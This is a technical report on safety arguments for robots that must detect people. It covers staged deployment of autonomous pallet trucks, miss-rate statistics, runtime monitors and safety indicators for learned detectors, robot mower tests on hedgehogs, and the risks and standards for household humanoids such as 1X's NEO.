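*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a mathematical basis for using past safe operation to justify the next stage of deployment. It estimates the probability that the fleet will complete that stage without an accident, which is easier to establish than a very low accident rate over the fleet's whole life. If nothing else is known about its safety, a fleet that has run for some time without an accident has only about an even chance of running for as long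 again without one. Prior evidence of safety improves that chance a great deal.

The table applies a simplified version to the pallet trucks, with 90% prior confidence that their rate of failing to stop is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each stage lasts half a year. The last column gives the worst case over all failure rates for the remaining 10% of prior probability, given no failures in earlier stages.

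| Stage | Trucks | Hours in the stage | Chance of a failure to stop, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12,500 | 10% |
| 2 | 5 | 12,500 | 3% |
| 3 | 10 | 25,000 | 3% |
| 4 | 20 | 50,000 | 3% |
| 5 | 40 | 100,000 | 4% |

The maker can double the accumulated hours in each stage after the first while the risk per stage stays at 3 to 4%. If it put all 40 trucks into service at once and the 10% doubt proved justified, many more people would be in front of bad trucks before anyone knew. Stage 1 carries the most risk because nothing yet supports the prior confidence, so the maker should run it at low speed or with a supervisor who can stop the trucks.

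Bishop and colleagues expect vehicles that work in small numbers, on well-understood tasks in protected surroundings, to be easier to assess than cars sold by the million for public roads. Their example is a self-moving crane in a factory, and the pallet truck is similar. But without prior evidence, 200,000 hours without a failure, the total after all five stages, would support an upper bound of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. A staged release contains the risk while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't show that the truck meets a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

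### Lower speed and lower force

A maker can also reduce the evidence it needs by making collisions less harmful. A truck and load with a combined mass of 1,500 kg have about 1,700 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s and 68 joules at 0.3 m/s. Suppose a failure to stop causes a serious injury one time in five at the higher speed and one time in 50 at the lower. The same limit on serious injuries then allows ten times as many misses at the lower speed, so the camera can miss up to one person in 1,000, and 3,000 encounters are enough.

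Engineers can measure impact forces in a few dozen trials, whereas demonstrating a low miss rate takes thousands of encounters. Even at low speed, a heavy truck can crush somebody against a rack if its motor keeps pushing, so besides limiting the speed, the maker has to limit the drive force or fit a bumper that cuts the power on contact.

### Miss rates and performance levels

The limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour came from the PL d band, which engineers devised for control system failures. IEC 62998 applies the same limits to failures to detect people, and the Fraunhofer team compared its detector's miss rate with the PL b limit. It is disputed whether limits devised for control system failures can legitimately be applied to missed detections.

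The best argument for the comparison is that performance levels ultimately express a tolerable amount of harm. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) sets out a rationale for assigning a PL or SIL from quantities such as exposure, the chance of avoiding harm, demand rate and a tolerable risk limit. On this view, an injury counts the same whether a transistor failed or the detector missed the worker. IEC adds that other considerations can override the quantitative approach "in many cases and for good reasons".

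The opposing view is that the hourly limits in IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 concern random hardware failures, while engineers treat software errors as systematic and control them through the development process. The separation is not complete. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software and tabulates the failure-free demands or hours needed for each SIL. The table is in an informative annex, so it is not binding, and the standard states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Burton also separates the two, analysing errors that come from a trained model's weaknesses and leaving faults in the computer that runs it to functional-safety standards.

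The practical differences matter more than the labels:

- **Duration.** A dead scanner stays dead until somebody notices, so one failure can affect every demand in a shift. A miss is over in seconds. To compare the two, the maker has to convert both into failures to stop, using the actual rate of demands.
- **Addition.** If hardware failures use up the whole allowance of 10⁻⁶ and misses use it up again, the truck fails to stop twice as often as the limit allows.
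- **Who bears the risk.** A hardware failure can affect anyone who comes next, while misses fall repeatedly on the same kind of person. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, the fleet fails to stop for somebody once in five years. If all these failures concern the ten people who relabel pallets, each of them faces a 2% chance every year.
- **Stability.** Component makers can estimate hardware failure rates from large numbers of identical parts. A miss rate changes with the season, the site and the staff.

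Other industries handle this difficulty in different ways. According to Bishop and colleagues, civil aviation sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, but for software design faults it relies on good development practice instead of statistical demonstration. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both good development practice and independent evidence, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach suits a learned detector better, because good development practice alone would not have revealed the crouching worker.

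A maker can therefore use the PL figure as a ceiling for the combined rate of hardware failures and missed detections, allocating a share to each and reporting results separately for the people most at risk. It should not label the detector itself "PL d" based on a miss rate, because a customer would assume the label also covers failures that were not tested.

### Principles for accepting what remains

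Even a well-supported estimate does not determine whether the risk is acceptable. Betschinske and colleagues list four principles that ISO 21448 offers for deciding this. The table applies them to the finished truck, which has an estimated collision rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 0.02 a year for the fleet. It assumes that one collision in ten is fatal and that 400 people work in the aisles.

| Principle | What it asks | Result for the trucks |
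|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Would any further measure be worth its cost? | Not yet met if a cheap labelling bench would remove most of the crouching |
| No worse than the existing system (GAMAB, from the French) | Is the new system at least as safe as a comparable one? | Met, since forklifts would cause 0.1 collisions a year |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Does the system add only a little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group? | Met on average, with 5 deaths per million people a year |
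| Positive risk balance | Does the system prevent more harm than it causes? | Met, with 0.08 fewer collisions a year |

MEM comes from railway engineering. The lowest natural death rate, that of older children, is about 2 in 10,000 a year, and the usual limit for one technical system is 1 in 100,000. The average risk per person from the trucks is half that limit. But if the ten people who relabel pallets bear half of the total risk, each of them faces 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit. Positive risk balance and GAMAB can hide the same problem, because the total number of collisions can fall while the risk to a few people rises.

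Three of the principles depend on numbers that are hard for a small maker to find. GAMAB and positive risk balance need an accident rate for forklifts, and MEM needs the number of people exposed and the share of collisions that kill. Betschinske and colleagues class all four principles as quantitative, but ISO lists ALARP as an example of an acceptance criterion and allows such criteria to be qualitative. A maker can often show in words that a bench costs little and removes a known danger. Under ALARP alone, though, a maker could still accept a dangerous truck because every improvement to it is expensive. The sensible approach is to set a fixed risk ceiling using MEM or GAMAB, check it for the most exposed group, and apply ALARP to any risk below it.

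Betschinske and colleagues know of one other principle, "effectively no fleet incidents". Taken literally, it allows more risk per vehicle in smaller fleets. If a maker tolerates one expected collision over the life of the fleet, each truck in a fleet of four is allowed to be ten times as dangerous as each truck in a fleet of 40.

### Who signs

In the EU, the manufacturer signs a declaration that the truck conforms to the law. An integrator that joins several machines into one installation counts as the manufacturer of the whole and signs for that. The employer signs no such declaration but has to assess the risks to its own workers. None of the three can calculate the residual risk alone, because each knows different parts of it:

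| Quantity | Who can best determine it |
|---|---|
| Demands per hour | Employer and integrator, from the routes and shifts |
| Share of people outside the scanner's plane | Employer, by observing the work |
| Miss rate for these people | Manufacturer, from staged encounters |
| Share of failures that injure someone | Manufacturer for speed and force, integrator for clearances |

The manufacturer's sign-off therefore applies only under stated conditions, such as at most one person outside the scanner's plane per 100 truck-hours. If the handbook lists the miss rate and this assumption, the employer can check the assumption by observing the warehouse for a week before accepting the trucks. With only "PL d" in the handbook, the employer accepts a risk that nobody has calculated for its warehouse.

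## What can monitoring of deployed robots reveal?

Monitoring shows a robot maker where its robots stop unnecessarily, but it seldom shows whom they fail to detect. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 deals with problems that appear in use, but a robot's log has no entry for a person it never detected. If a pallet truck passes 20 cm from a crouching worker without detecting them, its log looks the same as if the aisle were empty. The maker can discover the miss only if a source other than the detector reveals that the worker was there. Self-driving cars have the same imbalance. According to *Failing to Learn* (2017), test drivers can flag false alarms fairly easily, because the car often stops or swerves for an object that isn't there.

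### Signals of a missed person

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and camera disagree | A person whom only one of them detected | Anyone both missed |
| Late braking | A person whom the detector found only at short range | Anyone it never found |
| Emergency stops by staff | Danger that somebody saw in time | Danger nobody saw, and the reason for the stop unless staff record it |
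| Near-miss reports | Events that no sensor recorded | Events that workers did not notice or prefer not to report |
| Overhead cameras | People outside the view of the truck's sensors | People under racking, and anyone the video software or reviewers overlook |

The truck can record late braking with almost no extra effort by logging how far away each person was when the detector first marked them. If the detector usually marks people 3 m ahead but marks a kneeling technician at 1.2 m, the truck still stops within its usual 1.05 m. That leaves a margin of only 15 cm, but nobody complains because the truck stopped in time.

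Overhead cameras give the most independent record, though they usually need their own learned detector. *Monitoring RAS operation*, undated guidance by Wang, Wang and colleagues on the University of York's website, describes a camera above a cell shared by one worker and one robot arm. A trained network draws a box around each. The system treats boxes that don't overlap as safe, an overlap of up to 10 pixels as potentially dangerous, and a larger overlap as dangerous. It can then slow the robot or warn the worker. The team calibrated the camera five times, found a spread of 5 cm in the positions, and enlarged the boxes by 15 cm for 99.7% confidence.

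That margin covers errors in a person's position, but it doesn't protect a person for whom the software draws no box. The software discards any classification with less than 80% confidence, so it would drop a worker classified at 79%, although the team expects later images to make up for this. Its training images of people came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and few of these show people from directly above. The guidance gives no miss rate, and Wang and colleagues state that the method is not certified for industrial use and should not be the only safety system. A warehouse could still use such a camera to check the trucks. But if the camera's detector and the trucks' detector were trained on the same photographs, they would probably miss some of the same people.

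### Estimating how many people both sensors missed

Two incomplete logs can give an estimate of the people missing from both. Suppose the scanner logs 500 people in one aisle, the camera logs 480, and 475 people appear in both logs (all figures illustrative). The scanner alone logged 25 people and the camera alone logged 5. Since the camera found 475 of the scanner's 500 people, its detection rate seems to be 95%. If it also finds 95% of the people whom the scanner misses, the number missing from both logs is about

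25 × 5 / 475 ≈ 0.3

Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The calculation assumes that the camera detects people the scanner missed at the same rate as people the scanner found, and crouching workers break this assumption. Suppose the 500 people in the scanner's log were all standing or walking, and ten others crouched on pallets outside the scanner's plane. The camera found 475 of the 500 but only five of the ten. The scanner's log still contains 500 people and the camera's 480, with 475 in both, but five people are missing from both logs, 19 times the estimate. Counting each posture separately would not solve the problem, because the scanner logs no crouching people and the formula for them becomes 0 × 5 / 0, which is undefined.

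Mistaken entries make the estimate too large. For example, if the scanner logs the wheels of hand trucks as legs, the 25 is too high. The maker can use the estimate to notice a change from one month to the next, but not as evidence that the robots detect almost everyone. That evidence requires people to review a random sample of overhead video.

Misses can also cluster when the second system is a monitor built to catch the first one's errors. In *Safe Perception* (2022), such a monitor looked for objects that a self-driving car's perception had overlooked, and the objects it still missed were all heavily occluded. *Safe Perception* treats these misses as harmless because at least one other car was always between the self-driving car and the missed object. This reasoning is weaker in a warehouse, where a worker half hidden by a pallet can step out from behind it.

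### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A *runtime monitor* checks a detector while it is working, and can slow the truck or save an image for review. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three tasks that researchers often mix up:

- *ODD monitoring* checks the stated operating conditions, as the truck's light meter does.
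- *Out-of-distribution monitoring* looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a new type of coat.
- *Out-of-model-scope monitoring* looks for inputs that this particular detector will get wrong, familiar or not.

Whether an image is familiar does not determine whether a detector will handle it correctly. The crouching worker might count as familiar because the training set contained a few people like him.

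The opposite error, a false alarm, is also common. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, cite the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. Its uncertainty may rise sharply under a black ceiling, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. They warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. A monitor also has to detect both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and changes that build up over months.

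Early monitors raised many false alarms. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested three of them on four networks that classify small pictures. To catch 95% of the images from one unfamiliar collection, the monitors had to reject between 46% and 72% of the familiar images, partly because some kinds of object appeared in both collections. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, but another finding still matters. A monitor's ability to separate familiar from unfamiliar images could differ by 10 to 20 points between versions of a network whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A maker therefore has to retest the monitor each time it retrains the network.

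In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch trained a monitor to predict a standard detector's misses directly, using photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anybody. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose image model and rejects the image when the two don't match. They set its false-alarm rate to 5%, so it rejects about one in 20 images in which the detector has missed nobody. The table shows the share of people the detector found in the images each monitor accepted.

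| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Six unfamiliar kinds of image, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Three adapted out-of-distribution methods | 65.1 to 65.5% | 29.8 to 32.8% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 84.5% | 34.2% |

The share rises because the monitor rejects images in which the detector misses many people, not because the detector finds more of them. The out-of-distribution methods hardly help with ordinary photographs, where a miss may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. On the unfamiliar images, which include cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the new monitor loses most of its advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues claim in their conclusion that the monitor achieves 85% on both kinds of image, but their results contradict this.

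Even the better result would be hard to use on the truck. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. The truck can't slow down for each one. The fleet would also save about 72,000 images an hour, so the maker could review only a random sample.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, connects such signals to the *safety case*, the documented argument that a machine is safe enough. A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to respond. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post, explains that the rate at which a camera misses people, such as 1%, is not an SPI without a threshold, because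 how good the camera has to be depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle works.

*Lagging* indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions, while *leading* indicators give warning beforehand. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. For example, a pallet truck fleet that just meets the acceptance criterion has one collision in ten years, so counting collisions would reveal a problem far too late.

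A leading indicator could test an assumption behind that criterion. The maker assumes that someone crouches in a truck's path once per 1,000 truck-hours, or about 17 times a month across the fleet. If that is right, the count will reach 27 in only about 1% of months, so 27 is a reasonable threshold for doubting the assumption. If seasonal staff crouched five times as often, the count would reach 27 in about ten days. All these figures are illustrative. Overhead cameras or observers would have to count the crouching people.

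Some violations can be detected only from fleet-wide data. If the safety case allows one failure to stop per million hours, a single failure is weak evidence of a violation, but three in one year of fleet operation would be very unlikely if the robots met that limit.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, the number of crouching people might stay the same while their clothes change. They propose a further indicator that responds when an accident happens without warning from any lower-level indicator. This would show that the set of indicators was incomplete, but only after the harm had occurred.

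A robot maker would also have to supply most of the content. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition of UL 4600, uses road vehicles as its worked example. Many of its prompts apply to other ground vehicles, but it includes no extensive lists for them. The standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk, so two makers could follow it and choose very different thresholds.

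### From a finding to a new release

Suppose that in November a truck brakes late for a picker in a new hooded coat (the figures here are illustrative). The scanner detected his legs, but the camera first detected him in the ninth of the 13 images in which detecting him could still have prevented a collision.

The maker first has to judge how serious the miss was. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats a miss as hazardous only if it occurs in the region that matters to the vehicle. In its example of a stopped car ahead, the tracking software loses the car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. By the same reasoning, eight consecutive misses are serious if the person is directly in front of the truck, but not if they are at the far end of the hall. The maker then searches its stored images for the same coat and finds that the detector missed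 six of 40 people wearing it the entire time they were in front of a truck.

All 40 trucks run the same detector, so they all have this weakness. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from slowing the robots to closing off areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. How quickly the maker must act depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has risen. Here the trucks slow to 0.3 m/s wherever people wear the coat, and the warehouse hands out light-coloured vests. These measures should start before the diagnosis is complete, because retraining may take weeks.

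The maker then collects images of the coat, retrains the detector and runs the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters. The comparison is valid only until either version would have made the truck brake, because after that the camera would have had a different view. In 30,000 encounters, the new version finds 30 people whom the old one missed and misses four whom the old one found. It misses fewer people overall, but if all four were kneeling, the retraining has made the trucks more dangerous for people who kneel. The maker has to resolve this before release. It also needs some encounters that the developers have never seen, because if they repeatedly adjust the detector against one set of recordings, it will perform better on that set than in the aisles.

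The old detector's operating record does not fully apply to the new version, so the maker should approve that version for a few trucks first and keep the lower speed until their results are in.

Smaller updates need less work. UL 4600 requires makers to reduce the risks of software updates and to consider whether the indicators also need updating. The table suggests which work would need revisiting after different changes in the pallet truck example.

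| Change | What the maker has to show again |
|---|---|
| New log format | The indicators still receive correct data |
| Higher detection threshold, to reduce needless stops | Miss rates for every group of people |
| Retrained detector | Miss rates, joint misses with the scanner, performance of the monitor |
| Higher speed | Stopping distance, images available before the last chance to brake, severity of a collision |
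| Move to a cold store | The operating domain and everything that depends on it |
| New work clothes, same software | Whether the training and test images cover them |

The last row involves no update. Hodge and colleagues note that a change in the surroundings can require a new detector, a new monitor and a revised safety case. A maker that reviews its safety argument only when it releases software would overlook the coats.

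### Limits on collecting images

The most useful records are also the most intrusive, because an overhead camera that catches one crouching worker also films everybody else all day. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires, and German works councils have a say in introducing equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour. A maker can reduce the intrusion by deleting video after a few days unless it shows a possible missed detection, and by agreeing in writing that managers will not use it for discipline. The agreement also protects the quality of the evidence, because workers who expect blame are likely to stop reporting near misses.

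Some sites forbid image uploads, for example to protect trade secrets. The trucks can then send only counts, such as how often the scanner and camera disagree. Counts are enough for many indicators, but the maker cannot use them to retrain a detector. To get images for retraining, someone could review the originals on site and restage the encounter elsewhere with volunteers. Where uploads are allowed, blurring faces first is simpler, but it alters the images, so the detector may respond to them differently.

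Images from homes are more sensitive still. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had ended up in closed social media groups. One showed a woman on a toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that arranges for people to label training data, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted some of them. iRobot said that it never sold these development robots and that their users had agreed in writing to the recording. Any maker that retrains a detector on images of people it missed is likely to need similar labelling. Consent to recording does not prevent leaks at that stage, so the maker also has to control who can open and copy the images.

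Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn. Published counts of how often working robot fleets have failed to detect people are hard to find, even for 2025 and 2026. An employer who wants a maker's figures from other sites may have to make them a condition of the purchase.

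## Are homes too open-ended for these safety arguments?

The safety argument for the pallet trucks depends on a company that controls the warehouse, trains the people in it and notices when conditions change. A home has no such company, so it is very hard to show that a robot is safe if it may do any chore in any room. It is easier if the robot's speed, tools and tasks are limited so that safety depends little on its person detector.

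### Five premises

The argument that homes are too open-ended has five premises:

1. Nobody controls the layout, which differs between homes and changes daily.
2. The people have no training, and there is no site manager.
3. Children and pets spend much of their time on the floor.
4. The robot may meet or pick up almost any object.
5. Nobody makes sure that the robot stays within its operating conditions.

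If all five hold, the maker cannot describe the robot's surroundings well enough to find the hazardous scenarios before sale, and ISO 21448 relies on such a description.

Robots have begun to cope with the varied layouts of homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes a test of Helix 2.5, a neural network that the Californian company Figure uses to control a humanoid. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where Figure had collected no training data. It completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a similar network trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Figure reported these results itself, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that the company does not consider general humanoid robotics solved. The trials also measured whether the robot completed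 chores, which does not show whether it would avoid injuring someone while doing them.

The lack of training is a bigger problem. A warehouse can keep visitors out of its aisles, but a household has guests, babysitters and grandparents, and may have children too young to follow safety instructions. One adult may act as a site manager by setting the robot's schedule, but that adult is also untrained and wants the robot to keep working so that the laundry gets done.

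Small children and pets can be below a scanner's plane and in postures rare in training images. They also cannot judge the danger. The pallet truck's maker assumed that four in five people the truck failed to detect would pull back in time, but a sleeping infant cannot do this.

The number of objects in a home matters less if the robot is designed not to handle most of them. According to *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*, an article in the newsletter Artificial Corner, 1X has built its home humanoid, NEO, not to pick up anything heavy, hot or sharp. A robot can measure weight through the load on its arm and heat with a temperature sensor, without knowing what the object is. Sharpness is harder to detect because the robot has to recognise objects such as a knife or a broken glass.

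The most serious difficulty is enforcing the robot's operating limits. Koopman and Widen demand that the robot do this itself, but to enforce a limit such as "no children in the room", a home robot has to detect children. If it misses a child, it also fails to detect that it has left its operating domain. Owners can't be relied on to enforce the limits instead. Some let their robot mowers run after sunset, when hedgehogs are active (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*).

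### What tests of robot mowers found

Robot mowers already work around homes with moving blades, and researchers have measured what happens when they meet a small body on the ground. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) drove 18 mower models at hedgehogs that had died in rescue centres. They tested each model on four weight classes of hedgehog in three positions, for a total of 216 tests.

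No mower changed course before contact, not even those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. In the 54 tests with young hedgehogs under 200 g, no mower detected the animal, although some passed over it without visible damage because it was lower than the blades. With larger animals, many mowers nudged the body and turned away, while others drove over it. Injuries ranged from small punctures to a partial decapitation, but some models never caused any damage.

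The 2021 study found significantly less damage from mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass. Skid plates and front-wheel drive also seemed to help. These results are weaker than they look, because the analysis treated repeated tests of the same model as independent and only five models had fixed blades. The 2023 study, which tested 19 models and accounted for differences between them, found no reliable effect of any technical feature. However, only two of those models had fixed blades, so the study does not refute the earlier finding about pivoting blades.

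The later tests used recently independent young hedgehogs weighing 250 to 600 g. One mower appeared to avoid an animal without touching it, but the team could not reproduce this. The hedgehog's height was the best predictor of injury. The risk rose with height up to about 7 cm and then fell, probably because very low bodies pass under the blades and taller ones push against the mower hard enough for it to detect them.

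In Europe, CENELEC's mandatory safety rules for these mowers require the blades to stop when a sensor detects that the machine has been lifted, tilted or obstructed. To protect feet, mower standards generally rely on the geometry of the housing. A tester pushes a rigid, foot-shaped probe against the housing, and the probe must not reach the blades. This protection doesn't require the mower to perceive people, but a housing that keeps out an adult-sized probe may still let in a child's smaller foot.

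Rasmussen and colleagues want to add a hedgehog test to the CENELEC rules. It would run 60 trials with each of two sizes of dummy, and a mower would fail if it injured a dummy once. By the same 95% calculation used for the pallet trucks, a mower that passes could still injure up to about one in 20 hedgehogs of a given size. The smaller dummy is 7 cm high and represents an independent juvenile. That height is a reasonable choice because the risk peaks there, but the test leaves out the youngest animals, which no mower in the 2021 study detected, so a "hedgehog-safe" label would not cover them.

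### Slow, light and weak robots

The most promising reply to the open-endedness argument is that a robot doesn't need to detect every person if it is nearly harmless. Some of the mowers came close to being that safe. But a slow, weak robot does fewer chores and takes longer over them.

1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a soft-bodied robot that weighs 30 kg and walks at 1.4 m/s. Its kinetic energy at that speed is about 29 joules, less than half that of the loaded pallet truck at 0.3 m/s. 1X also gives a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. This measure from car crash testing combines how hard and how long a head accelerates, and US crash rules allow 700 for an adult dummy. 1X does not state on the page how fast NEO was moving or whose head the figure applies to, and the HIC does not cover burns, cuts or crushing.

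The same specification lists a top running speed of 6.2 m/s, at which NEO would have about 580 joules of kinetic energy. It can carry 25 kg, and a load that heavy dropped from 1 m lands with about 245 joules. Software can cap the speed and the load, but the safety argument then depends on that software.

Comparing a robot vacuum cleaner with a humanoid carrying a pan shows where this reply fails. As an illustration, suppose the vacuum cleaner weighs 4 kg and moves at 0.3 m/s, while the humanoid weighs 30 kg and carries a pan holding two litres of water at 90 °C, with the pan and water weighing 3 kg together.

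| Hazard | Robot vacuum cleaner | Humanoid with the pan | What the humanoid's detector has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or driving into a person | 0.2 joules | 32 joules at 1.4 m/s, 1.5 joules at 0.3 m/s | Little, if the robot moves slowly |
| Falling over | Cannot fall over on a level floor | About 265 joules for the robot alone | Find a child or pet near its feet |
| Scalding | Carries nothing hot | Two litres of hot water | Find anyone within reach of a splash or of the handle |
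| Sudden stop | Harmless | Can spill the water | Find people early enough for a gentle stop |
| Stairs | A sensor under the body detects the edge | A fall brings down both robot and water | Find people on the stairs as well as the edge |
| Infant asleep on the floor | Bumps into the infant and turns away | Can trip over the infant and drop the pan | Recognise a motionless child, perhaps under a blanket |

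The vacuum cleaner needs a sensor for stairs, but its safety does not depend on recognising people. A soft, low body might still fail to trigger its bumper, as the hedgehogs did with some mowers. Because the vacuum cleaner is light and slow, such a failure matters much less than it does with a mower's rotating blade.

Limiting the humanoid's speed removes most of the danger in the first row but hardly any in the others. The hot water would release about 440,000 joules as it cools to body temperature, whatever the robot's speed. Even a small part of that heat can badly scald a child.

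The water also limits how hard the robot can brake. When the robot slows at rate *a*, the water at the edge of the pan rises by about *ra*/*g*, where *r* is the pan's radius and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the pan is 24 cm wide and the water is 3 cm below the rim, the water reaches the rim when the robot brakes at about 2.5 m/s². A sudden stop makes the water slosh roughly twice as high, so the practical limit is nearer 1.2 m/s². Walking slowly helps if the detector finds the child, because a robot that brakes at this limit after a reaction time of 0.2 seconds needs 1.1 m to stop from 1.4 m/s but only 0.2 m from 0.5 m/s.

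A locked lid would help more, because it works even if the detector misses the child and the robot falls. ISO 12100 puts such inherently safe design measures first. The lid would not help with frying, and the outside of the pan would still be hot.

### Limits on tasks and rooms

The maker can also narrow the operating domain. "Fold laundry in a bedroom with the door shut and nobody else inside" is far easier to analyse than "help around the house". However, a narrower domain makes the robot less convenient. According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO's owners can mark places the robot may not enter, but it then cannot clean them.

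A task that sounds harmless can be dangerous. A robot might make a bed while an infant is asleep under the duvet, pulling the duvet straight and putting a pillow on top. The infant may suffocate even if the robot moves slowly and gently. Restricting the robot to bedrooms does not prevent this, and a restriction on bed-making helps only if the robot can establish that the bed is empty. A pressure mat under the mattress could detect someone in the bed without a camera, but an infant might be too light to trigger it.

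Scheduling chores for when everyone is out reduces exposure. As an illustration, if the robot works 500 hours a year and somebody is unexpectedly at home for 2% of that time, people are exposed for only ten hours. Those hours may include a child who is home ill and asleep on the sofa, so the few remaining encounters could be among the most dangerous. Door sensors and a confirmation from each adult's phone would reduce the chance of a mistake, but these checks could still miss a toddler, who has no phone.

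### A survey of each home

A technician could visit each home before the robot starts work, record stairs, glass doors and the cooker, and fit gates where necessary. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, two hours of work would add $300 to the $20,000 price of a NEO. This works well for features that rarely change. A gate at the top of the stairs also protects people below even if the robot's map is wrong.

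The survey becomes outdated when the household changes. A baby who could not crawl two months ago may now be under the kitchen table, and a visitor may bring a dog unannounced. The maker could have the robot stop working unless an adult renews the survey every few months, but that adult would still have to recognise which changes matter.

Large sales could also provide evidence. SMARTmania reports that 1X's factory can initially build up to 10,000 robots a year. If 10,000 robots each worked two hours a day, they would log 7.3 million hours a year. They would reach the 3 million hours required for a limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour in about five months, compared with 15 years for the pallet trucks. However, the maker would collect this evidence in customers' homes after the sale, and the logs would still omit people the robots never detected.

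### A remote operator

A person watching through the robot's cameras may recognise an infant under a blanket when a detector does not. 1X offers remote help from staff it calls Experts. According to SMARTmania, the owner schedules each session and lets the Expert connect, and lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. The Expert sees the room through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level.

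This service helps NEO with chores it has not learned but does not provide continuous supervision, so the Expert will usually be absent when a child walks in during ordinary work. An Expert who is watching may have a poor view of the floor behind a pan, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture for privacy, which could make a child's posture harder to judge. The network delay also adds to the stopping distance.

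Continuous supervision would be expensive. At two hours a day, a robot needs about 60 hours of supervision a month. 1X's advertised $499 monthly subscription would leave about $8 for each of those hours, before paying for the robot itself. One operator could watch several robots, but could not give each full attention.

An operator could be worthwhile for a few tasks, such as carrying something hot, if the robot had to wait for the operator to check the room before starting. The robot would also need to stop safely if it lost the connection while crossing the kitchen.

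### Standards for robots in homes

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for these robots. The 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants (such as wearable devices that help people walk) and person carriers. It requires makers to reduce risks in the same order as ISO 12100. It allows for robots that touch people as part of their work, unlike standards that mainly keep people and machines apart.

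A second edition would widen the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use. ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, describes requirements based on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and information on functional safety. The entry excludes industrial and medical robots and does not mention learned perception. ISO's entry for an earlier draft, *Robotics* (2024), states that the draft has no requirements for carrying people or taking part in road traffic. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 and still listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026.

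UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in North America. Its requirements add to those for the product's ordinary function, according to ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025). For example, a robot that also heats food would have to meet the requirements for a heating appliance. The main subjects of the first version were movement in several directions, fire and electric shock, external manipulation, classes of user and the surroundings (UL, 2020). Classes of user are particularly relevant to homes, because a maker cannot assume that everyone near the robot is a trained adult.

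A UL 3300 certificate applies to a particular robot and its intended use. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026) announced its first certificate for a robot in public places, Simbe's Tally, which scans shop shelves. This experience is relevant to homes because shops also have untrained people and children in them, but Tally has one narrow task, so its certificate is of little help in judging a robot that cooks, climbs stairs and makes beds.

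ISO has also begun work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that, like humanoids, have to balance. Another project, described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots, including service robots for people of "any age or ability", but it was still a working draft in April 2026. There appears to be no published international standard specifically for household humanoids yet, so a maker has to combine the general service-robot standards with its own analysis of falls.

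### What 1X tells its customers

1X's NEO is the clearest example of a humanoid offered to households in 2025 and 2026, although most early buyers have only reserved one. Figure and Tesla have also announced plans to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026, according to The Robot Report. SMARTmania reports that 1X gave its own employees priority for the first robots and expects to deliver to some US customers before the end of the year.

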